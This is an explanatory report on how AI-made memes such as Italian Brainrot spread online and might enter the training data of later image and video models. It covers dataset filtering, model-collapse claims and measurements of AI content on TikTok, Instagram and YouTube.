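# AI-Made Memes and the Training Data of Future Models

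## From a viral post to a training set: the path and the claims made about it

A meme is a piece of culture that spreads because people copy and vary it. People now make many memes with image and video generators, which are machine-learning models that produce pictures or clips from a written prompt. A meme counts as AI-made if a model produced all or most of it, however much work a person put into writing the prompt and choosing among the results. Some of these memes spread widely. Fortune (2025) reported that Italian Brainrot, a family of absurd AI-made creatures with mock-Italian names, went from short videos to a hit game on the platform Roblox.

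A model's training corpus is the collection of text, images or video it learns from. Developers gather much of this material from the public web, where memes are also posted. An AI-made meme can therefore enter the corpus of a later generator, whose own pictures then go online. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, describe model outputs "reentering the training stream" and so altering the culture that the next generation of models will learn from. Some writers expect culture to grow more uniform as a result, or regional detail to fade. Others expect later models to develop new tendencies. All of these predictions depend on a series of steps, any of which can fail.

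### How a generator learns

Most image generators learn from images paired with captions, the text that accompanies them. These generators usually have two networks, according to AI Engineer (2026), which summarises a conference talk by the researcher Sander Dieleman. The first network learns to compress an image into a set of numbers, called a latent, and to turn latents back into images. The second learns to produce new latents.

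That second network commonly learns by removing noise. The training program takes the latent x of an image and mixes it with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and predicts the direction from image to noise, ε − x. Training adjusts the network's internal settings slightly after each error. After training on enough pairs, the network can start from pure noise and a new caption and work backwards to a plausible picture. Video generators apply the same idea to sequences of frames.

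In this way, the network learns a statistical association between words and visual features. A character's name will usually work in a prompt only if it appeared with the character's picture in training, so it matters who writes the captions. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) took the captions for *LAION-5B* from alt-text, the description that a page's author can attach to an image in the page's code. Parts of their open dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs were used to train Stable Diffusion, an early and widely used image generator.

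Many developers now have a model write the captions instead. *Lens* (2026) describes a set of about 800 million images, each with a long English caption by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If a fan posts a picture of an invented creature, half cat and half teapot, the fan's alt-text would probably give its name. A captioning model whose training data didn't include the creature will describe a cat with a spout, and the picture will enter the corpus without the name. Developers can counter this loss. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Qwen, lists "knowledge captions", which add background information to the description of what is visible in an image.

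Some systems train mostly without captions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA-Image*, used about 220 million training samples, more than 90% of them images alone. A second model, which can interpret images, derived the guiding signal from the same region of the image that the generator was learning to produce. Such a generator could learn something of a meme's look without any accompanying text, but written prompts could draw on it only after later training had linked words to images.

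Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and uses a broad corpus, while later stages use smaller, selected datasets. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers pretrained it for 700,000 steps, then continued pretraining at higher resolution for another 250,000. Supervised fine-tuning took only about 10,000 steps on strictly filtered and partly hand-picked images, with each adjustment to the model a tenth as large as at the start of training. Next, the model generated images, reward models built from people's judgements scored them on qualities such as beauty and fit to the prompt, and the developers trained the model to produce images that scored higher.

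A stray meme from the web would most likely enter a training set during pretraining. AI-made images in the later stages are mostly there because a developer chose to include them. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025), for instance, lists several fine-tuning sets that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, including one with 180,000 items. Training one model on purpose on the outputs of another is called distillation. It doesn't require a viral post, so an effect of distillation is weak evidence that memes have the same effect. This division between stages is not absolute, since the Qwen developers add synthetic data partway through pretraining.

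### The five links

The path from a viral post to a later model has five links: posting, selection, settling, collection and training.

The path begins when someone writes a prompt, looks at what the generator returns, and posts one result online. The rejected results go no further, so human taste has shaped the material before any audience sees it.

Users then share an item, imitate it or ignore it, and a platform's ranking system shows a few items to millions of people and most to hardly anyone. Curation means choosing which outputs survive in this way, and the term also covers the choices of dataset builders. In the Blog of the APA's *Rot, Rinse, Repeat* (2025), the consultant Alexandra Frye describes how platforms reward whatever draws a quick reaction, and how creators then turn the successful formats into formulas.

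Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, has published the stronger claim that reposting and endorsing AI-made material feeds it into future training sets, but this does not happen automatically. A "like" doesn't create a new page for developers to collect. Developers also delete duplicates, as *Lens* and the Qwen report both describe, so a picture that users copied a million times may count only once or a few times. Variants with a new figure or setting are more likely to stay in the training set, and people make many variants of memes.

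A meme settles when copies of it, or writing about it, end up somewhere a data collector can find them, such as a wiki, news article, shop listing or video archive. It can settle as an image, a video or only text about it, and the form determines which models can learn from it. A video generator needs clips, but a language model can learn a meme's name, backstory and standard jokes from an article without pictures. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and distributes the copies for free, publishes plain-text extracts separately from its full page records, so a developer can use the text about a meme without the image.

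Text about a meme may also influence generated images indirectly. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a ready-made language-and-vision model to interpret prompts and another language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones. If either was trained on text about a meme, it could supply a description that the image network never learned to associate with the meme's name.

Collection often begins with a web crawl, an automated copy of publicly reachable pages. Common Crawl publishes one about every month, and its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes an interview in which Common Crawl's main crawl engineer called the collection "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist. The crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a site states what automated visitors may read, so the crawl leaves out large parts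 of social media. It therefore misses much of where memes circulate, but it does pick up memes that have been reposted on open pages. A developer that owns a platform, or buys data from one, does not face this restriction.

To turn a crawl into a set of image–caption pairs, Schuhmann and colleagues searched the page records for image tags with alt-text and downloaded the images separately. They dropped texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard every pair that scored below a threshold. Just under 6 billion of some 50 billion candidates remained. Memes whose captions are jokes with no visible connection to the picture tend to fall below that threshold.

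Some developers add an AI-content filter, a classifier or rule that removes AI-made items. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026) uses a classifier and also blocks whole sites with a high share of generated images. Other filters can remove memes without checking whether they are AI-made. The *Lens* developers remove images that are blurry, watermarked or rated low on an automatic measure of beauty, and a screenshot of a screenshot may fail all three tests.

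In the last step, a later model trains on what remains. How much any one meme influences the model depends on how many related items survived, what their captions say and which stage of training they entered. When people post the new model's output, the path becomes a loop. At the end of 2025, Frye judged that the "brain rot" style of social media was "not yet a true feedback loop", because platforms promoted the style but model training did not yet reinforce it.

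### Three claims, and a term that blurs them

*Model collapse* is the term that most often conflates different worries. Broadly, it means the loss of variety and accuracy when models learn, generation after generation, from model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early form from a late one. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of a distribution, meaning its rare items, such as a motif known in only one region. The mathematics starts from the fact that a finite sample will miss some of these items. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any rise in error on real data to the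 appearance of items that the real data never contained. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) likewise notes that the field has no general definition.

The link between model collapse and cultural effects is even looser. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative economy, moves from model collapse to a "technological monoculture" and a bias towards Western perspectives within two paragraphs. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026), on websites that people build by describing them to an AI, warns that training on such sites may reduce variety and erase niche subcultures. These arguments combine three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

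One claim is that training on AI-made memes makes a model's output less varied. Homogenization is a measured fall in the variety of a set of works. To measure it, a researcher can generate many images from the same prompts, convert each image into a list of numbers so that similar images lie close together, and take the average distance between them. The claim would gain support if a model with AI-made memes in its training data produced images that lay closer together than those of an otherwise identical model trained without them. Sameness in a single generator's output is not enough, because a model that has never learned from another model's pictures can also produce generic images. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) draws this distinction for a study that ran generators repeatedly without retraining them.

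Another claim is that local specificity disappears. This is the detail that ties a work to a particular place, language or community, such as the lettering on a shop sign or a pun that works in one dialect. Averages can hide its loss. If a generator gained fifty new styles but could no longer render one region's festival dress, the average distance between its images might well go up. To support the claim, researchers would need a list of local details, drawn up by people who know them, and would have to show that later models render them correctly less often and that AI-made material in the corpus was the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the loss of rare data can fall hardest on marginalised groups. People might also replace local meme formats with AI-made ones without any model being retrained, and evidence of that would have to come from what they post.

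The remaining claim is that later models acquire different references or values. References are what a model recognises and brings up. A new one is fairly simple to detect, because a newer model can name a character from its picture, draw it from its name, or mention it unasked, and a model without the relevant data cannot. A new reference adds to a model's repertoire, so on its own it is, if anything, evidence against the claim of growing uniformity.

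A change in a model's values, meaning its measured preferences and dispositions, is harder to establish. A model may recognise a cruel joke without becoming crueller. Evidence would have to come from different results on tests of preference or behaviour between models that differ only in whether they learned from the material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) predicts that the make-up of the crawlable web will affect the writing conventions of later models and the information they give. This could happen without any change in their values.

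Comparing two commercial models released a year apart reveals little about how AI-made memes in the training data affect a model's values or the variety of its output, because the developer will also have changed the model's size, training methods and filters. It is easier to trace how a model came to recognize a new meme. If the model has no access to a search engine, it almost certainly learned about the meme from its training data, though possibly from text about the meme rather than the image itself.

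### Which evidence reaches which link

Each available kind of evidence covers only part of the path from a single meme post to a change in a later model.

| Kind of evidence | Links it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case histories of particular memes | Posting, selection, settling | Whether any developer collected the item |
| Measurements of feeds and web crawls | Selection, settling, the raw input to collection | How much survives a developer's filters |
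| Developers' accounts of their data | Collection, and the stage of training at which data enter | Whatever a developer does not disclose |
| Mathematical models | Training over many rounds, with selection as an assumption | Whether real corpora meet the assumptions |
| Laboratory experiments | Training, sometimes with selection, on a small scale | Platforms, crawls and commercial filters |
| Studies of culture | Posting and selection, through the variety and local detail of what people and generators produce | Whether retraining caused any change |
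| Tests of what models learn | Training | Which route the material took into the corpus |

Findings about the different parts of this path can be only partly combined, because they concern different forms of material. A count of AI-written pages in a crawl is relevant to memes only when they end up as text, and an experiment that retrains an image generator on its own pictures has no bearing on what a language model learns from an article about memes. Video is the hardest form to trace because many AI-made memes begin as clips on platforms that a public crawl does not reach.

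## Case histories: how AI-made memes arise, spread and change

Italian Brainrot began as a few short TikTok clips in January 2025. By that summer, children on several continents knew its characters by name, and in the spring of 2026 shops in Hong Kong and Oslo were selling them as toys. "Brain rot" is slang for trivial online material and the mental dullness it supposedly causes. "Italian" comes from the mock-Italian voice-over on the early videos. Several research groups have studied the meme, so the evidence of how people copied and changed it is unusually good.

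### A recording, a shark and several possible authors

The sound of the Italian brainrot meme Tralalero Tralala came before its picture. Barchiesi and Lovink's *The Story of Italian Brainrot* starts with a meme from late 2023 in which the actor Dwayne Johnson appears to swear in Italian and uses the phrase "trallallero trallallà", which Italians know from folk lullabies. In September 2024, a TikTok user called @burgermerda reportedly made a recording around the phrase. In it, "Adam", the default male voice of the speech generator ElevenLabs, rhymes curses against God and Allah, then tells of a boy who can't stop playing the video game Fortnite. In January 2025, someone added the recording to an AI-made picture of a shark in blue Nike trainers, and the shark became known as Tralalero Tralala.

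Nobody has settled who that person was. Schiavo and Andrao (2026), in *Talking About Brainrot*, give the usual answer, @eZburger401, but add that this user may only have re-uploaded the audio. They report that TikTok soon banned the account, probably for the blasphemy. The newsletter algofolk, in *The material life of Italian Brainrot*, credits @amoamimandy. Both could be right if one person posted the sound and the other added the shark. Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna (2027), in *Italian Brainrot and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite newspapers that name @noxaasht. That looks like a mix-up, because @noxaasht is the Indonesian creator of a different character, Tung Tung Tung Sahur, who appeared some weeks later.

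Other users copied the formula. They combined an animal or a person with an object or a food, gave the result an Italian-sounding name, and had a synthetic voice describe it. Bombardiro Crocodilo is a bomber plane with a crocodile's head, Lirilì Larilà is an elephant with a cactus for a body, and Ballerina Cappuccina is a dancer with a coffee cup for a head. According to Dinu, Florescu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissonant ballerinas and crafty carrots*, Ballerina Cappuccina's creator is apparently Romanian and described the early characters as a satirical experiment that both mocks and celebrates kitsch.

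Users made the cast with several different generators. Dinu and colleagues found traces of ChatGPT, Kling, Runway and several other programs, mostly through watermarks, which some users had cropped or blurred. People may have contributed more to the words than to the pictures. Daniele Zinni, an Italian meme-maker whom Barchiesi and Lovink interviewed, thought that the texts "didn't read like machine output".

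### From TikTok to YouTube, Roblox and toy shops

Zinni describes a second wave that began when people who spoke no Italian found the videos and responded with reaction clips, rankings and staged battles between characters. Fabian Mosele, an Italian animator living in Germany, made a clip of the characters at an underground rave. Riddle (2025), in *Gen Z's beloved 'Italian Brain Rot' is unproductive and pointless*, reported that the clip drew about a million views overnight and had passed 70 million by September 2025. In *Italian Brainrot*, an article published by Free Malaysia Today, the news agency AFP reported even larger numbers on YouTube.

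| Item | Platform | Views | Date of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Tralalero Tralala shark video | TikTok | 7 million | by August 2025 | Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna |
| Ballerina Cappuccina | TikTok | over 55 million | first half of 2025 | Riddle |
| "Brainrot Rap" | YouTube | 116 million | August 2025 | Free Malaysia Today |
| "Learn to Draw 5 Crazy Italian Brainrot Animals" | YouTube | 320 million | August 2025 | Free Malaysia Today |

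These figures count plays, so a child who watches one song thirty times adds thirty. Reporters also tend to pick figures because they are large. Even so, it is striking that a drawing lesson tops the list. A child who follows it makes a hand-drawn copy of an AI-made original, and a scan of that drawing would probably pass a filter for AI-made images.

The date of the peak is uncertain. Idil Galip, who lectures on digital culture at the University of Amsterdam, told AFP in August that the trend had peaked one or two months earlier. Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna found that Google searches for "brainrot" were highest in August. But their data stop on 8 August, so they couldn't have seen a later peak. Some of those searches were also probably for a game.

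In the Roblox game *Steal a Brainrot*, players take characters from one another's bases, and more popular characters are worth more in-game money. At its peak, the game had over 24 million players at once, according to LSJ's *Who owns brainrot*. One video of a small child sobbing over a stolen character had 46.8 million TikTok views by September 2025, Riddle reported.

Toys followed quickly. The algofolk writer first heard of plush versions from a friend at a Bangkok market in August 2025, then found rubber figures, stickers and trading cards in Italy. The Italian publisher Panini and the toy company Skifidol sold stickers of the characters. On the packets, they reserved all rights while stating that the characters were "developed with the support of AI". Many of the characters came from users they did not credit.

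The toys may matter more than the clips as a path into training data. A shop listing typically pairs a clear photograph, which isn't AI-made, with the character's name, and datasets built from web crawls tend to keep that kind of image and caption.

As the characters moved into shops, sellers dropped the offensive material. In the original voice-over, Bombardiro Crocodilo bombs children in Gaza. Barchiesi and Lovink quote a seller who later praised a figure of the character for mixing "military might with reptilian flair". They also found that newer characters relied more on absurdity than on shock.

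Schiavo and Andrao's figures partly support this. They examined 44 Italian Brainrot videos that Italian schoolchildren had named from memory, and 33 contained neither swearing nor violent themes. Yet Tralalero Tralala and Bombardiro Crocodilo, whose videos contained both, were among the four characters the children named most often. The researchers traced each character to its original source, but some of the children may have seen only a cleaned-up version.

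### An Indonesian drum in an Italian cast

Tung Tung Tung Sahur draws on an Indonesian Ramadan custom and has no Italian origin. People beat drums before dawn to wake their neighbours for sahur, the meal before the day's fast. One of these drums is the kentongan, a hollow piece of wood with a slit. On 28 February 2025, the day before Ramadan began in Indonesia, a young TikTok user known as Noxa posted a wooden figure with a face, arms and legs.

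Noxa used seven prompts to make the image, according to Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). In the clip, an Indonesian voice warns that the creature visits anyone who ignores three calls to sahur. Noxa later told AFP that the idea came from the drumming, a sound familiar from earlier years.

Noxa's post belonged to an Indonesian trend for "anomali" characters, which had borrowed from the Italian ones. Viewers elsewhere added the figure to the Italian cast, and fans made it a partner of Ballerina Cappuccina in the cast's love stories. The Straits Times reported that by October 2025 many people saw it as the most famous character.

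People kept the name in these retellings, and with it the drumbeat ("tung tung tung") and the word for the meal. The original clip also kept its Indonesian narration as it spread. But many viewers did not recognise the drum. A 12-year-old tourist in Tokyo told AFP he had taken the character for a baseball bat. Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna knew that it came from Indonesia, but they described it as a humanised wooden trunk holding a mugdar, an Indian club. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, from the US radio station WNYC, called it a wooden stick with a face, holding a baseball bat.

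The meme's spread may not be the only cause of this confusion. Some of Noxa's prompts asked for a drum from a neighbourhood watch post, but at least one asked for a club, so the picture was ambiguous from the start. No one has surveyed how many viewers recognise the drum, but a caption written without the Indonesian context would probably read "log with a bat" and not mention Ramadan.

Toy sellers have relabelled the character in different ways. The algofolk writer found a box of Tung Tung Tung Sahur figures sold as "Indonesian Brainrot", which restored part of the character's origin, and a keychain of the same character in Hong Kong labelled "Kowloon Souvenir". A Chinese series of brainrot figures took its name from the *Shan Hai Jing*, an ancient bestiary.

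The best-documented case of 2026 is the fight over who owns Tung Tung Tung Sahur. Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa, asked one of the companies behind *Steal a Brainrot* to negotiate a licence. That company sued instead, WNYC reported. By August 2026 the suit was eight months old, according to GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur is testing the limits*. The game's side argues that nobody owns the character because an AI generator made the image.

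Noxa's side bases its argument on the drum. In a broadcast carried by WVPE (2026), an advocate named Stein argued that the character expressed Noxa's culture and was therefore a person's work. The programme explained the kentongan and its purpose to American listeners. The lawsuit has thus brought renewed attention to a local detail that many fans had never known.

### What changes from one language to another

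One character's history can't show whether such local variation is common. Dinu and colleagues looked for it by comparing the words, sound and pictures in 240 TikTok videos, 120 in Italian and 120 in Romanian. Half the videos in each language were popular, which usually meant at least 100,000 views or 10,000 likes.

The Romanian videos featured Morcoveață (a boy shaped like a carrot), the balaur (a dragon from Romanian folklore) and national figures such as the poet Mihai Eminescu, alongside global characters such as Sonic the Hedgehog. Some videos carried propaganda about the Romanian presidential election, often with extreme nationalist undertones. Italian videos made fun of politicians such as Emmanuel Macron and often misspelled their names.

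The researchers also asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess each video's language from the images alone. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and its clues included the Carpathian Mountains. This suggests that the images carried some local detail.

Other differences are harder to interpret. Italian texts rhymed more, with an average score of 0.22 against 0.18, and a classifier rated them as much more negative. Italian voices covered a wider range of pitch, about 162 hertz against 119. Dinu and colleagues suggest that this reflects both the speech generators and each country's style, but their data can't separate the two. They also report that the Italian texts were less predictable, but they measured this with GPT-2, an old language model trained mainly on English, so the result may reflect GPT-2's training more than the memes themselves.

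The design probably exaggerates variety because the team left out re-uploads, translations and repetitive songs, which are the plainest forms of copying. Half of the videos in each language also came from themes the researchers had picked separately, such as political satire in Italian and Morcoveață in Romanian, so some of the gap between the languages may come from that choice.

Even in this sample, some elements were very uniform. One piece of music accompanied more than half of the popular Romanian videos. Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna likewise found one Brainrot song in more than 346,000 short videos and another tune in 746,000. People seem to have filled a shared template with local characters, so a researcher would find growing uniformity or growing variety depending on whether they compared only soundtracks or only characters.

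Popularity was hard to predict. The text's mood, absurdity and rhyme made no significant difference. Videos with faster cutting tended to be more popular, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. A faster overall pace had a correlation of 0.28 with popularity in Romanian and almost none in Italian. The paper calls these features "strong predictors", which overstates the correlations. Gemini did no better than chance at identifying the popular videos.

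### Who watches, and how strongly they react

Schiavo and Andrao surveyed 89 pupils aged 12 to 14 in the Italian province of Trento in May 2025. All but two had heard of Italian Brainrot, and 54 said they knew it well. The pupils gave 679 answers when asked to name characters. They named Tung Tung Tung Sahur, an Indonesian character, most often (69 mentions), followed by Ballerina Cappuccina (61) and Tralalero Tralala (59).

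Of the 44 videos behind the names, 28 were in Italian, eight mixed Italian with another language, six were in Indonesian, one was in Croatian and one was in Spanish. Of the 87 pupils who knew the meme, 60 said they had seen such videos on YouTube and 33 said TikTok, so a study of TikTok alone would miss much of what these children watched.

Only 19 pupils had tried to make their own character, and eight had succeeded. Making a new variant was apparently much rarer than watching one, even with generators that need only a written prompt. Nearly all the pupils knew that AI had played some part. Their schools had chosen to join a digital skills programme, and all the children lived in one province, so the percentages don't describe children in general.

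Olivares-Delgado and Delgado-Laguna measured how viewers reacted. They took the 30 most-viewed TikTok videos for each of ten characters, 300 in all, and calculated an engagement rate:

engagement rate = (likes + comments + shares) / views × 100

A video with a million views, 200,000 likes, 20,000 comments and 30,000 shares would score 25%. The average across the ten characters was 25.5%, from 17% for Lirilì Larilà to 33.7% for Ballerina Cappuccina. The researchers call this unprecedented and compare it with about 10.5% for influencers with over a million followers.

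That comparison is unfair because it sets the biggest hits of one genre against the ordinary output of popular accounts. The paper's table gives 15% to 50% as the usual range for viral material on TikTok, and 25.5% is well inside it. The study shows that successful Brainrot videos drew typical reactions for successful videos. It also dates Lirilì Larilà and another character, Chimpanzini Bananini, to June 2025, although 30 of the Trento pupils had named the first and 35 the second in May.

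The same study's video counts are more useful for understanding training data, since developers remove duplicates but may keep variants. The researchers found about 150,000 TikTok videos under Ballerina Cappuccina's hashtags, 136,000 under Tralalero Tralala's and 90,000 under Tung Tung Tung Sahur's. These totals are rough because one video can carry several hashtags, and Dinu and colleagues found that users often add misleading tags to get TikTok to recommend their videos.

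### One style for everyone, and images made for reach

In late March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days people were uploading family photographs and old memes and asking for them in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait as his profile picture. Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, said users had made more than 700 million images in roughly the first week, a figure that covers every style.

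People invented new figures for Italian Brainrot, but in the Ghibli portraits they kept the same look and changed only the subject. A set of these portraits would be uniform in colour and line but very diverse in the people and places shown. Removing duplicates would eliminate few of them, because every photograph is different. They would also give a later image generator little that is new, since ChatGPT's model must already have learned the style to produce it. At most, they might make that style more common in the training data.

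In early 2024, images known as Shrimp Jesus, which showed Jesus with a body made partly of shrimp or other sea creatures, spread on Facebook. The owners of Facebook pages posted them, along with many other AI-made pictures, to attract attention they could make money from. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, who studied 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images, reported in 2024 that some owners sent their followers to low-quality websites, while others tried to sell products that did not exist. Facebook also showed such images to people who followed none of the pages, and some commenters evidently thought they were real.

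Barchiesi and Lovink see a resemblance between Shrimp Jesus and the hybrids of Italian Brainrot, but the variants arose differently. Brainrot fans added characters and plots because they enjoyed them, whereas a page owner who posts Shrimp Jesus for reach has reason to repeat whatever worked last time. The Shrimp Jesus images became a meme partly because onlookers who found them ridiculous then shared them as a joke.

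### Famous memes and missing originals

Journalists and researchers write about memes that are already famous, which may not be typical. Zinni called the first wave of Italian Brainrot "kind of an outlier" because its characters were original enough to surprise people. Zinni observed that after Google released its video generator Veo 3, Italian users turned to realistic clips of fake street interviews, many of which recycled old jokes about Neapolitans or Arabs. Those clips are also local, but they rely on stereotypes. Studying famous memes can't show how much of an ordinary feed consists of AI-made video of any kind, which has to be measured separately.

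None of these histories follows an item into a training corpus, but they narrow down what a data collector could find. TikTok banned the account that people most often credit with Tralalero Tralala, the shark in trainers, so the earliest video may survive only in copies. Descriptions are easier to find. Fans run an online encyclopedia of the characters, which Schiavo and Andrao used for English translations of the narration. News reports and shop listings add more names and pictures. A later model could learn about the shark from any of these pages.

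## Measurements: how much AI-made material is in feeds and web crawls

The memes that journalists write about are a tiny fraction of what generators produce. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimated that text-to-video services generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion clips a year. The team wanted to know how much electricity these services use, so its estimate includes all generated clips, even those that nobody posted.

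### How many clips generators produce

Few companies publish such figures, and the researchers could count only two services themselves. For 54 days between February and April 2026, they crawled the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and recorded 3.3 million videos, or about 22 million a year. They also checked a running total on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, about every five minutes for 90 days, and estimated 111 million videos a year. For six other services, they converted figures from the companies' own announcements to yearly rates.

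| Service | Clips a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 3.8 billion | 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, divided by four |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | 660 million | 275 million in five months |
| Higgsfield | 560 million | an estimated 35% of 800 million AI-made items in six months |
| MiniMax | 430 million | over 600 million in about 17 months |
| Kling (Kuaishou) | 360 million | about 30 million a month in late 2025 |
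| Vidu (Shengshu) | 267 million | over 400 million since April 2024 |
| HeyGen and Sora | 133 million | the researchers' own counts |

These rows add up to the lower figure of 6.2 billion, and Grok Imagine makes up about 60% of it. Its row is based on one month's output, which xAI announced in February 2026. Grok Imagine renders about four versions of a clip for each prompt, and the researchers counted the four as one. Counting every version would have brought the total to over 17 billion. Counting the four as one makes sense for a study of memes, since a user who gets four versions of a joke will probably post one at most.

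The upper figure of 9.5 billion includes services with weaker evidence or none. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has disclosed no count for its generator Seedance, so the researchers assumed about a billion clips by analogy with Kling and Grok. Some clips may also be counted twice because Higgsfield resells other companies' models.

OpenAI closed Sora's app and website in April 2026, soon after the crawl ended. The closure shows how quickly the supply can change and makes the count harder to repeat. Sora's feed was the only source where the researchers could look at individual clips, and they used those clips to estimate the typical clip length for the whole industry.

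People seem to generate about as many videos with AI as they upload to YouTube, which reports more than 20 million uploads a day, or about 7.3 billion a year. But the generated clips last 6.5 seconds on average, while a random sample of YouTube videos averaged more than ten minutes, so generators produce about 1% as much footage as YouTube receives. For TikTok, Coignion and colleagues used another team's census, which estimated 269 million posts on one day in April 2024. If people had posted every generated clip on TikTok, the clips would equal about 7% of its posts by number and 2% by length.

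About 46% of the posts the census sampled were no longer public, so they could not be collected.

The estimate excludes still images. The number of ChatGPT images made during the Ghibli trend suggests that people generate far more images than videos, though that week was exceptional.

### What appears in search results

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) measured how many AI-made clips people see when they search TikTok and Instagram, which can't be worked out from the number of clips generated. Their report for the research organisation AI Forensics, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, covers searches in June 2025. They chose searches over feeds because a feed adapts to each viewer and shows more AI-made clips to anyone who engages with them.

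The team opened new accounts with internet addresses in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched for 13 hashtags: #trump, #zelensky, #pope, #health, #history and their translations. It avoided tags such as #brainrot to measure how much AI-made material people see without looking for it. Two people then judged whether the top 30 results of each search were AI-made from the pictures alone, with captions and labels hidden. After some practice, they disagreed on about 4% of items, which they discussed case by case.

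About a quarter of TikTok results contained AI-made imagery on each date checked, 183 of 720 on 16 June and 161 of 690 ten days later. Of these, 60 and 41 respectively also included ordinary pictures, so only about 17% of results on either date consisted entirely of AI-made imagery. Instagram's share was much lower. The report's text gives it as 4.9%, but the table lists 19 items among 690 results, which is under 3%.

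On TikTok, the share of results containing AI-made imagery varied widely by topic. In Germany, it was about 40% for #history. For #health, it ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the country and date. It was more than half for one papal hashtag in Poland on the second date, while the Spanish #papa returned no such imagery, partly because "papá" means "dad" and many of the videos were about fathers. The researchers had picked some topics because AI-made images of them had already gone viral, including one of the pope in designer clothes. A different list of hashtags could easily have produced an average well below a quarter.

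Some of the items were clearly memes, such as clips of Donald Trump as a toddler. Others were fake street interviews, imagined scenes from history or pictures of the inside of the body. Over 80% imitated photographs or film. The quarter therefore includes AI-made imagery of all kinds, not just memes.

Of 140 different AI-made videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose latest ten posts were all AI-made imagery. On Instagram, only two of 13 AI-made posts came from such accounts. Stanusch and colleagues call these "Agentic AI Accounts" and believe that their owners automate some or all of the work. The ten-post test can't prove that, because someone who made and posted each clip by hand would also pass it.

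The concentration matters for training data even without proof that the accounts are automated. Many of them repeat one format with small changes, so a few busy accounts could add hundreds of near-identical jokes to a training corpus.

The study found little sign that TikTok's search ranked AI-made videos higher than other videos, though users sent them to friends about 1.15 times as often.

### How often platforms label AI-made posts

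A developer who relied on the platforms' labels to exclude AI-made posts would miss many of them. On TikTok, 58% of the AI-made items in the first collection and 41% in the second had neither a label nor any other disclosure. On Instagram, only three of 13 AI-made items had a label.

Creators disclosed AI use in 17% of the TikTok videos that combined AI-made and ordinary pictures, compared with 53% of those that were entirely AI-made.

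TikTok says it can automatically label videos whose files contain a provenance mark, which is a watermark or metadata record showing that the video is AI-made. But the researchers found only one label that TikTok had added itself, and creators had added the rest. TikTok also accepts a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, so a dataset builder would have to search the text as well as the labels.

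When the team checked, Instagram's label did not appear on the web version of the site. A program that collected those pages as a visitor sees them would find no label, even on posts labeled in the app. Meta, which owns Instagram, also doesn't require users to label still images, the usual form of a meme.

### What new accounts see

Feeds are harder to study, and the best-known figures come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. For its *AI Slop Report*, Kapwing staff opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. They classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", which Kapwing defines as compulsive, nonsensical video that is "often generated with AI". The two groups can overlap, so the counts can't be added together, and some of the 165 may not be AI-made.

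In May 2026, Kapwing did the same with a new TikTok account. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop. This count included anything with obviously AI-made visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices. It would therefore include both a clever AI-made meme and a compilation of ordinary film clips with a synthetic narrator.

Kapwing concludes that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but it ran the two tests seven months apart and used a single account for each. AI-made video may have become more common on both platforms between the tests. The 59% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if the 500 videos had been chosen independently. They weren't, because TikTok chooses videos partly from what a viewer has already watched, and someone who pauses to decide whether a clip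 is AI-made may appear interested in it. A heading on Kapwing's page also gives the share as one in three, which doesn't match the company's own count.

A separate Kapwing sample of 10,742 TikTok videos from popular hashtag pages provides a rough check on the AI Forensics study. In Kapwing's history category, 33.5% of videos were slop, within the range Stanusch and colleagues found a year earlier. In health, the share was 33.8%, about twice their highest figure for that category. AI-made health videos may have multiplied in that year, but Kapwing's different hashtags and looser definition could also explain the difference.

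Children's videos had by far the highest share of slop in this sample, at 57.4%, compared with 1.3% for fashion. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of the 100 videos were slop. Training data drawn from a platform's children's videos would therefore contain much more slop than data drawn from its fashion clips.

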